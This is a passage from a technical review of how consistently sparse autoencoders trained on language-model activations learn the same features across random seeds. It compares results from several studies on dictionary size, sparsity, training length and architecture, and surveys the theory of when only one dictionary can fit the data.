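| Latents with a match in another run | 42% | About 75% |

Some of these differences should raise the GPT-2 figure and others should lower it. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, which helps explain the 75%, but they also found that longer training raises overlap, which should increase the figure for their own SAEs. The site probably doesn't explain the gap either, since in their tests on GPT-2 the residual stream gave less overlap than the MLPs. Both studies found that overlap falls as the number of active latents, $k$, rises, so part of the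 gap could come from a difference in $k$.

In a second experiment, closer to the Pythia set-up, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated text. At layer 7, 57% of latents were stable. Each stable latent has a reappearance probability of at least 0.95, so the mean over the whole dictionary must be at least 0.54. The overlap is therefore at least 12 points above 42%, even though the dictionary size is the same and the model is nearly the same.

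The matching rule probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. Any pair that passes the strict rule has a decoder cosine above 0.7, so it also passes the decoder-only rule. On the same SAEs, the strict rule can therefore only give an equal or lower figure. One-to-one matching by itself changes little, so any large difference should come mainly from the encoder requirement. That requirement had a very large effect on the MNIST SAEs of Jedryszek and Crook. Its effect is probably much smaller for the Pythia SAEs, because their encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. Applying both rules to one pair of Pythia SAEs would show how much of the gap comes from the matching rule.

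The share of latents that never recur also depends on the definition. Gerasimov and colleagues would not count a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.1 as unstable, but it has a 43% chance of going unmatched in eight runs. The 35% from the nine Pythia SAEs doesn't contradict the 10% for GPT-2, because it includes some latents that would recur occasionally with more runs and reflects the stricter matching rule.

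### Earlier reports of over 90% overlap

Before these studies, published evidence suggested that seeds made little difference. Leask and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 8, using 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE. They used this comparison as a reference point for their main question, which was how SAEs of different sizes relate.

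In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also compared SAEs trained with different seeds on GPT-2, at layer 6. They plotted each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other run and found that standard ReLU SAEs learned similar features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite both studies as evidence of more than 90% overlap.

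Even then, two SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained end to end with different seeds learned quite different features. The training loss measured how well the language model's predictions were preserved when the SAE's output replaced the original activations, but it did not require the SAE to reconstruct those activations. When the researchers added a term for reconstructing the activations at later layers, SAEs with different seeds learned similar features.

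Paulo and Belrose attribute the high early figures to smaller dictionaries and the ReLU architecture. However, the SAEs of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia experiment, although only about 26,000 were alive in the standard SAE at layer 6. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries both much smaller and much larger than the Pythia SAEs, from 768 to 98,304 latents.

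Architecture is the better supported explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 and found that 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable at an L0 of 62. The early reports were probably right about the SAEs they examined, although their matching rule ignored the encoder, which made matches easier to find. Their findings don't carry over to TopK SAEs, which many researchers have since adopted for their better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

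### The same text in the same order

Both main studies gave every run the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of the starting weights. An independent replication would vary more than the starting weights, because a team that retrains a dictionary from scratch will usually shuffle the activations differently and may also sample different text.

Two runs with the same batches in the same order update their weights on the same inputs at every step. Runs with different data orders don't share this influence, so the figures of 42% and 75% may overstate how far two fully independent runs would agree. The effect could be small when both runs draw billions of tokens from the same source. Measuring it would require runs that start from identical weights and differ only in data order.

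*SALVE* (2025), a study of editing neural networks through autoencoder latents, trained ten autoencoders, varying both the starting weights and the shuffling. Each learned a distinct set of latents. Because both changed together, the result can't show how much the shuffling contributed.

Changing the source of the text has a much larger effect than changing the seed, according to *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post about SAEs trained on GPT-2. The author matched latents by their nearest decoder cosine:

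| What changed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed, 3,072 latents, OpenWebText | 83% |
| Seed, 6,144 latents, OpenWebText | 66% |
| Seed, 12,288 latents, OpenWebText | 55% |
| Text, the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Text, OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text, TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories consists of short, simple stories, so it lacks much of what appears in general web text. The Pile and RedPajama are both broad collections, yet SAEs trained on them still matched on fewer than a third of their latents. The seed results come from only one pair of seeds at each size, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Comparing datasets also reveals little about the effect of reshuffling, because a new dataset changes which features occur and how often, and reshuffling doesn't. But the comparison does mean that a team changing both the text and the seed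 should expect much less than 42% or 75% of the latents to recur.

### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Every SAE in the original *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so comparing these published dictionaries can't show how many features recur when only the seed changes.

A common seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they would with different seeds. If two SAEs have the same dimensions and the program draws their weights in the same way, each latent initially points in the same direction as the latent with the same index in the other SAE. For SAEs of different sizes, the initial overlap depends on how the program fills the larger matrix.

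Earlier work used *Gemma Scope* to match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the SAEs sharing a seed. Adjacent layers have similar activations because each layer adds only an update to the residual stream. Two SAEs that start from the same directions and train on similar activations may well end up with similar latents. A close match between layers could then mean that the model carries a feature forward, or it could partly reflect the common starting point. Retraining one of the SAEs from a new seed would help separate these explanations.

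Differences between SAEs in the collection are easier to interpret when the SAEs have the same dimensions, because they then start from the same weights. If two such SAEs, trained at the same layer with different sparsity settings, learn different latents, the difference must come from the sparsity setting or from something else in training, such as the data each job received.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their own SAEs with 16,384 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 2B and found that between 56% and 68% of latents were stable across seeds and at most 4% were unstable. These were TopK SAEs, whereas *Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU, so the percentages don't apply directly to the published dictionaries.

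## How dictionary size, sparsity and training length change the overlap

The number of features that recur under a new seed depends heavily on the training setup. Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time for their Pythia-160M SAEs. Overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or raised $k$, the number of latents active on each token, and rose when they trained longer. Later studies mostly support these trends, with some clear exceptions, but disagree about which architecture gives the most reproducible dictionaries.

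### Dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. Overlap is lower for Llama 3 8B than for Pythia-160M, which fits this conclusion, but the Llama dictionary is larger only in absolute terms. It has about 32 latents per input dimension, while the Pythia dictionary has about 43. If dictionary size caused the lower overlap, the total number of latents must matter more than this ratio.

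In a broader test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three sizes at three layers of three language models. The table compares the smallest size with the largest. A latent counts as stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
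|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
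| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, which broadly agrees with the trend in overlap. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and of Pythia, however, larger dictionaries were clearly more reproducible by both measures. The unstable share rose in five cases and fell in four. At layer 7 of GPT-2 and of Gemma, both shares fell, so more latents were in the middle group, meaning they recur in some runs but not in others.

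The unstable share rose unusually sharply in layer 7 of Pythia, from 9.6% at the intermediate size of 32,768 latents to 46.8% at the largest size. This may mean that training went wrong at the largest size, for example because many latents died, but that is a guess.

Larger dictionaries had more stable latents, even when the stable share fell. At layer 18 of Gemma, the share fell from 68.1% to 50.9% as the dictionary became four times as large, but the number of stable latents rose from about 11,000 to about 33,000. The number more than doubled in all nine cases, even at layer 7 of Pythia. A team that wants as many reproducible features as possible may therefore still prefer a large dictionary, though any given latent is usually more likely to be reproducible in a small one.

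Part of the apparent effect of dictionary size may be due to training length. With $k$ fixed, the average latent in a dictionary four times as large fires on a quarter as many tokens, so it receives fewer updates from the same amount of text. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Gerasimov and colleagues increased the amount of text for larger dictionaries. In Liu's results on Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes reached similar scores relative to chance after enough training, which also suggests that larger dictionaries need more text. A fairer comparison would increase the amount of training text with dictionary size.

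### What a larger dictionary adds

Comparing seeds at each size shows how many latents recur, but not what the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent. Leask and colleagues studied this with a method they call SAE stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another and measures the effect on reconstruction. It works because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent. If $S$ is the set of latents kept from the first SAE and $T$ the set taken from the second, the stitched reconstruction is

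$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_1 + (1-\alpha)\, b_2 + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in T} g_j(x)\, e_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|S|}{|S| + |T|}$$

Here $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the activations and decoder vectors of the first SAE, $g_j$ and $e_j$ are those of the second, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two decoder biases. The biases need little attention because they are almost identical when the SAEs are trained on the same activations.

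Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues classified the larger SAE's latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it was above. They chose the threshold by adding latents one at a time from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to increase the error because the stitched SAE counted the same information twice.

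By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's mean squared error is 2.70 when this latent is inactive and 3.29 when it is active. The larger SAE's error rises half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

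Reconstruction latents from the larger SAE have to replace latents from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents from the two SAEs whose cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. In some groups, at least two specific latents replace one latent from the smaller SAE. This is called feature splitting, and Bricken and colleagues had already described an example, in which a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three latents in a larger SAE. In other groups, a single latent from the larger SAE is close to several from the smaller one. Swaps usually lower L0, which suggests that the larger SAE describes much the same information with fewer active latents.

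The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. They repeated the procedure on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. For those SAEs, the threshold that best separated helpful additions from harmful ones was 0.4, so 0.7 is not the right boundary for every model.

A latent that resembles several smaller ones may be a combination of them. To check, Leask and colleagues built a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE and gave it 2,304 latents, about four of which are active on each vector. The decomposition of "Einstein" includes meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The vector for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones,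 operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

These decompositions are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. They still help identify individual latents. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model used descriptions of the active meta-latents to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many meta-latents also closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries contain combinations of what small ones represent separately.

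A larger dictionary gives two runs more opportunities to differ, because rare features compete for the extra latents and there are many more possible combinations of features than a dictionary can hold. The stitching experiments do not show that runs with different seeds learn different rare features or combinations, though. Doubling the dictionary changed its contents far more than repeating the training did. Among the ReLU SAEs in this study, 94% of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size, while only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had one in the 768-latent SAE.

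### Sparsity

In TopK SAEs, allowing more latents to fire on each token makes the dictionary less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 at four values of $k$, the number of latents allowed to fire per token. Between $k = 32$ and $k = 80$, the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8% and the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. Explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, rose from 0.862 to 0.902. Every increase in $k$ improved reconstruction and reduced stability, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone tends to give a less reproducible dictionary.

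One possible reason is that latents far down a token's ranking contribute little to the reconstruction. If several alternatives would reduce the error almost equally well, different seeds can easily lead to different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues give a similar explanation, that tighter sparsity leaves fewer choices that depend on the seed.

Almost no latents were stable in the least sparse SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained, which used $k = 256$ on a small Pythia model. Most of the latents were dead, but few of the live ones were stable either, so dead latents can't fully explain the instability.

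Sparsity affects stability less in some other architectures. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs from 29 to 93, the stable share fell only from 62.4% to 60.2%, and the unstable share went from 4.9% to 3.8%. Explained variance rose from 0.841 to 0.902. Reconstruction can therefore improve without the loss of stability that comes with a higher $k$.

The sparsest TopK SAE isn't always the most consistent. Song and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and kept the one with the highest average similarity between runs (PW-MCC). On Pythia-160M the best value was 20, the lowest they tried. On Gemma 2 2B it was 80, with less agreement at 20 and 40. They argue that when $k$ is too small, an SAE can't represent every feature present on a token, so it merges or omits features inconsistently. The Gemma result fits this argument, but it rests on only two seeds.

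### Training length

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, but some latents remain specific to their run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained separate sets of GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, keeping the other settings from their main experiment. The share of unstable latents dropped quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. It was 9.8% at 1 billion tokens, so training on ten times as many tokens lowered it by only about two percentage points.

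The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. The unstable share had almost stopped falling, so most of the late gains must have come from middle-group latents that went from recurring in some runs to recurring in nearly all. Extra training therefore helps most with latents that already recur fairly often. The 8% figure applies to one layer, one dictionary size and one value of $k$, and results for other settings suggest that it would differ elsewhere.

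Song and colleagues tracked seven architectures on Pythia-160M over about 244,000 updates (500 million tokens). PW-MCC rose steadily for all of them. It was still improving at the end for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. BatchTopK started below some other designs, including Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), but later overtook them, so a shorter experiment would have ranked these architectures differently.

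Feature absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of seed dependence. In absorption, a latent for a general property, such as words that start with L, fails to fire on "lion" because a specific latent for that word fires instead. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption becomes more common as SAEs get sparser and train for longer. Both changes, however, increase the overlap between runs. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own MLP SAEs, though the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

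### How often a latent fires

The amount of training text affects some latents more than others, because a rare feature provides few examples to learn from. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by the lower of the two latents' firing rates.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
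| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Similarity rises in every row. At a steady rate of 2.4 activations per million tokens, a latent would fire only about 1,200 times over the 500 million training tokens, while one at 26,700 per million would fire more than 13 million times. But the rarest group is too small to affect the overall score much, and even the middle group averages only 0.837, so rare latents can't account for most of the disagreement in this SAE.

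Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern among their nine Pythia SAEs. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. But a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent with a counterpart in every run.

When $k$ increases at a fixed dictionary size, the average latent fires more often but overlap falls, so firing frequency doesn't explain the effect of sparsity.

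### Layer and training data

GPT-2 dictionaries become more reproducible in deeper layers. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs at each layer and found that the stable share rose with depth while the unstable share fell. In Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, the unstable share also fell with depth, but the stable share was lowest at the middle of the three layers tested. Pythia showed no steady trend after layer 4.

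The drop at Pythia's last layer further suggests that depth alone does not reliably predict overlap. The effect of activation type also varies by model. Paulo and Belrose found that in GPT-2 and SmolLM, a family of small open models, autoencoders trained on MLP outputs overlap more across seeds than those trained on the residual stream, but this does not hold in Pythia.

There is less evidence about the effect of the training text. Paulo and Belrose found seed dependence with several text collections, but they used a different collection for each language model, so the effect of the text can't be separated from that of the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues, who report that SAEs agree more across seeds when they train on text the language model generated. Cho and colleagues argue that outside text can be partly unlike anything the model learned from. If they are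 right, two runs may disagree more when the SAEs' training text is less like the model's.

### Whether ReLU or TopK SAEs agree more

The main disagreement concerns architecture. Paulo and Belrose compared several designs on GPT-2 and found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ReLU and TopK. Their results are for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

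| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

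BatchTopK and TopK gave nearly identical results at $k = 64$. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence, whether that limit applies to each token or to a whole batch.

Song and colleagues found the reverse. TopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC on both of their language models, and ReLU SAEs had the lowest. The table gives five of their seven architectures, with $k$ or the target L0 in brackets where there was one:

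| SAE | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 (20) | 0.790 (80) |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 (20) | 0.740 (80) |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 (40) | 0.741 (40) |
| ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 |

The first version of Song and colleagues' paper, from May 2025, contains a citation error that makes the dispute look more one-sided than it is. Citing Paulo and Belrose, it says overlap can be as low as 30% "for Standard SAEs", which it defines as ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The 30% came from a TopK SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, so it doesn't support the view that ReLU SAEs are less consistent, and Paulo and Belrose found that they are more consistent. The final version keeps the 30% but corrects the error by removing "for Standard SAEs".

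**Different scores.** PW-MCC is an average, whereas the GPT-2 results count matches above a threshold, and the two kinds of score can rank SAEs in opposite orders. But this can't fully explain the conflict. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the ReLU latents were stable, and each stable latent had a match in at least 95% of other runs. On average, at least 77% of the latents therefore had a match with a cosine of 0.7 or more. Even if all of those matches only just reached 0.7 and every other latent scored zero, the average cosine would be

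$$0.77 \times 0.7 \approx 0.54.$$

The ReLU SAE on Pythia scored 0.474, below this minimum. One-to-one matching is unlikely to explain the difference, since it changes little in practice. The two ReLU SAEs must therefore have differed in how reproducible they were, whichever scoring method is used.

The main conflict is over how well ReLU SAEs agree; the TopK results are much easier to reconcile. On Pythia, 83% of the TopK pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have exceeded 0.7, which is compatible with the GPT-2 figure of about 75%.

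Song and colleagues chose the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC for each architecture. On Pythia, this gave TopK its sparsest setting, $k = 20$, which probably explains part of its high score, since the GPT-2 results suggest that sparser settings favour agreement. The selection method doesn't explain the low ReLU score, because the ReLU SAE also had its best setting from the range tested. But that setting was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

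A dictionary might be more reproducible because it captures less of the activations. On GPT-2, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 explained 0.833 of the variance, while the TopK SAE with $k = 64$ explained 0.892. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But ReLU keeps most of its stability advantage over TopK when reconstruction is similar. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explained 0.856 of the variance, and 76.4% of its latents were stable. The TopK SAE with $k = 32$ explained 0.862, and 61.9% of its latents were stable. The ReLU SAE needed nearly three times as many active latents, however, and no comparison in the table matches both sparsity and reconstruction.

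At an L0 of 93, JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with $k = 80$ but had about a third as many unstable latents. So TopK's lower stability on GPT-2 isn't simply the result of better reconstruction.

Song and colleagues report that SAEs with similar reconstruction can differ substantially in PW-MCC, and they saw no strong trade-off between the two. The 2025 version of their paper doesn't give the explained variance of each architecture, so it is unclear whether their TopK and ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations equally well.

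The most promising explanation for the conflict is that many latents in the ReLU dictionary on Pythia rarely or never fired. Song and colleagues found a peak at zero in the distribution of its matched similarities and attribute that peak to dead latents. The ReLU SAE also had more latents in the lowest frequency groups than the TopK SAE, which had few dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung have suggested the same explanation.

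By a rough calculation, about half of the ReLU dictionary on Pythia would have to be dead for dead latents alone to bring the average down to 0.474. This assumes that the live latents matched as well as the TopK latents, with an average of 0.818, and that dead latents scored about 0.15, near the level expected by chance. If fewer latents were dead, the live ones must also have agreed less than those of the TopK SAE.

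JumpReLU's results fit this explanation too. It scored 0.495 on Pythia, where Song and colleagues again noted dead latents, but 0.741 on Gemma, where it was level with BatchTopK. This gap suggests that the ranking depends on how well each training setup worked, as well as on the architecture. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which may have kept more of their ReLU dictionary alive.

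The choice of language model could also matter. Both studies that found more agreement among ReLU SAEs made the comparison on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. A team could separate these explanations by training ReLU and TopK SAEs on the same model, matching their explained variance as closely as possible, and scoring live and dead latents separately. So far, the claim that ReLU SAEs agree more is well supported only for GPT-2.

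## Why separate training runs settle on different dictionaries

Many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations almost equally well, and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions only one dictionary can fit the data, but SAEs trained on language models do not meet those conditions. Experiments on artificial data, for which researchers know the true features, show several ways runs can diverge when the conditions fail.

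### A loss with many low points

A loss function is convex if the loss halfway between any two sets of weights is never higher than the average of the losses at the two ends. Such a function has no separate valleys, so gradient descent can approach the lowest possible loss from any starting point. The SAE loss is not convex. Swapping the two latents in a two-latent SAE doesn't change its loss. But if their decoder vectors are perpendicular, averaging the weights of the original and swapped SAEs makes both latents point in the same direction. The averaged SAE can't represent the two features separately, so its loss is higher.

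Seeds can disagree because the loss has minima at dictionaries with different features, not only at reordered copies of the same dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out that many combinations of dictionary and latent activations produce the same reconstruction, especially when there are more latents than dimensions. In Liu's experiments on modular arithmetic, for example, reconstruction stopped improving while agreement across seeds was still close to chance.

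Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces the nonconvexity of an idealised SAE to the limit on its number of latents. This SAE has an L1 penalty but no encoder, so training can set each input's latent activations freely. Dorrell rewrites the loss in terms of a matrix that records how similar the latent activations are for every pair of inputs. Reordering the latents doesn't change this matrix, and the loss is a convex function of it. With $N$ inputs, the limit on latents stops mattering once the dictionary has $N(N+1)/2$ of them, which is about $5 \times 10^{17}$ for a billion inputs, so the problem remains nonconvex at any practical size. Even with that many latents, one of the optimal dictionaries gives every input its own latent, which makes it useless as a description of the model.

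A real SAE also has to compute its latent activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that finding the best $k$ latents for an activation is NP-hard even when the dictionary is fixed, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The encoder instead approximates the search by picking its latents in a single step. Two runs can therefore learn different approximations as well as different directions.

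### When only one dictionary fits

Separate runs can learn the same dictionary even when the loss is nonconvex. If only one dictionary could reconstruct the data perfectly, every run that reached zero error would learn it. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a theorem of this kind in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Song and colleagues adapt it to argue that TopK SAEs can learn consistent features.

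The theorem relies on the spark condition. Call a set of latent activations $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are non-zero. A dictionary $D$ satisfies the condition if no activation vector has two different $k$-sparse descriptions:

$$D f = D f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

The spark of $D$ is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of decoder vectors, meaning a set in which one vector is a combination of the others. The condition is equivalent to

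$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

The factor of two arises because two $k$-sparse descriptions differ in at most $2k$ entries. If two different descriptions gave the same activation vector, their difference would combine at most $2k$ decoder vectors into zero, so those vectors would be linearly dependent.

For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent but all three together are not. The condition holds for $k = 1$ but fails for $k = 2$, where the point $(1, 1)$ is both the sum of the first two vectors and about 1.41 times the third.

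For a dictionary $D$ with $M$ latents that satisfies the condition, Hillar and Sommer construct a set of

$$N = k \binom{M}{k}^2$$

sparse descriptions with a useful property. Any dictionary $D'$ that exactly reproduces the resulting activation vectors, using at most $k$ latents for each, must have the form $D' = D P \Lambda$, where $P$ reorders the latents and $\Lambda$ rescales them. The two dictionaries are then the same in every way that matters for interpretation, apart from possible reversals of sign.

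$N$ must be large so that enough examples share the same active latents in both dictionaries. There are $\binom{M}{k}$ ways to choose which $k$ latents are active, and the construction includes $k\binom{M}{k}$ examples of each choice. A second dictionary also has only $\binom{M}{k}$ choices, so at least $k$ of the examples that share a choice in the first dictionary must share one in the second. Those $k$ examples span the subspace of their active latents, so both dictionaries must contain that subspace. Once all the subspaces match, their intersections determine the individual latents. For example, the plane of latents 1 and 2 meets the plane of latents 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of latent 1.

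The last step works because latents appear in many combinations. If latents 1 and 2 always fired together, the data would determine the plane they span but might not determine which two directions in that plane to use.

### How far real training is from these conditions

Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data in which three of the 16 true features were active at a time. There are 560 ways to choose three features from 16, so the theorem calls for $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ examples. For the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, it calls for about $10^{363}$ examples. Their longest training runs used $10^{10}$ tokens.

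These sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown they are necessary. Hillar and Sommer also prove that if the activation values are random, $k + 1$ examples of each combination are enough with probability one. This reduces the requirement to 2,240 examples for the small dataset and about $10^{182}$ for the GPT-2 SAEs. How much further it could fall is an open problem, but Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments that succeeded with less data than their estimates.

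The artificial dataset had 50,000 examples, or about 89 per combination. That is well short of 940,800 but far above 2,240. TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, while ReLU SAEs trained on the same data reached only 0.63. Training therefore isn't guaranteed to find an exact solution, even when that solution is unique. Hillar and Sommer leave convergence aside and note that proving it for such algorithms can be difficult.

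The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction. At $k = 64$, the GPT-2 SAEs captured about 89% of the variance in the activations, so two dictionaries could miss different parts of the variance and still score equally well. Hillar and Sommer left the case of noisy data to future work.

Real dictionaries may not satisfy the spark condition either. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents pointing in nearly opposite directions. Two exactly opposite vectors are linearly dependent, so one such pair would lower the spark to 2 and violate the condition for every $k$. A dictionary with a nearly opposite pair may still satisfy it, but so narrowly that small reconstruction errors could hide the difference between two descriptions.

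Checking the spark of a large dictionary directly is impractical because there are too many sets of vectors to test. Wang and colleagues list simpler alternatives, including a limit on the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors. In the usual form of this test, the limit is $1/(2k-1)$, or about 0.008 for $k = 64$. But a standard result called the Welch bound implies that any set of 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions contains a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.035, so no dictionary of that size can pass. Failing the test doesn't prove that a dictionary is ambiguous, because this test, too, is only a sufficient condition.

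Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary toward the spark condition. Suppose an SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly, and every possible $k$-sparse set of latent activations occurs for some input. Decoding any such set and encoding the result would then return the original set. Two different sets could not produce the same activation vector, because the encoder maps each vector to only one set. But no finite dataset can contain all of the infinitely many possible sets, and Song and colleagues accept that diverse data can only approximate this requirement. Language also rules out many combinations, such as a token being in both Arabic and Korean script.

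### Too many latents or too few

Song and colleagues used further artificial datasets to test what happens when the number of latents differs from the number of true features. They compared each TopK SAE with the true dictionary and with SAEs from other seeds, using the average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching:

| | True features | Latents | Match to true features | Match between runs |
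|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Spare latents | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with twice as many latents as it needs can represent every true feature well and still differ from SAEs trained in other runs. Song and colleagues explain that several latents may match one feature about equally well, and each run can learn a different selection of them. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and four latents. One run learns three copies of the first feature and one of the second, while another learns one copy of the first and three of the second. Both dictionaries contain both features perfectly, so each scores 1 against the true features. But one-to-one matching between the runs gives only two good pairs out of four, for a score of 0.5.

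Nearest-neighbour matching would give these two dictionaries a perfect score, since every latent has an exact copy in the other run. But on language-model SAEs, the choice of matching rule makes little difference. Lim and colleagues also found that latents with the closest neighbours tended to recur more often. So surplus copies probably explain little of the disagreement in real SAEs.

A larger dictionary may instead use its spare latents to divide the data more finely. Dorrell's analysis of the L1 penalty shows why. Suppose an input activates two perpendicular latents at strengths 3 and 4. The penalty is proportional to their sum, 7, but a single latent pointing directly at the input could reconstruct it equally well with a strength of 5, so using a spare latent this way lowers the loss. This process continues past the true features until every direction in the data has its own latent,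 except for inputs whose reconstruction isn't worth the penalty.

Different runs may well add latents for different combinations of features. This would fit the finding that overlap often falls as dictionaries grow, but Dorrell's analysis doesn't compare seeds.

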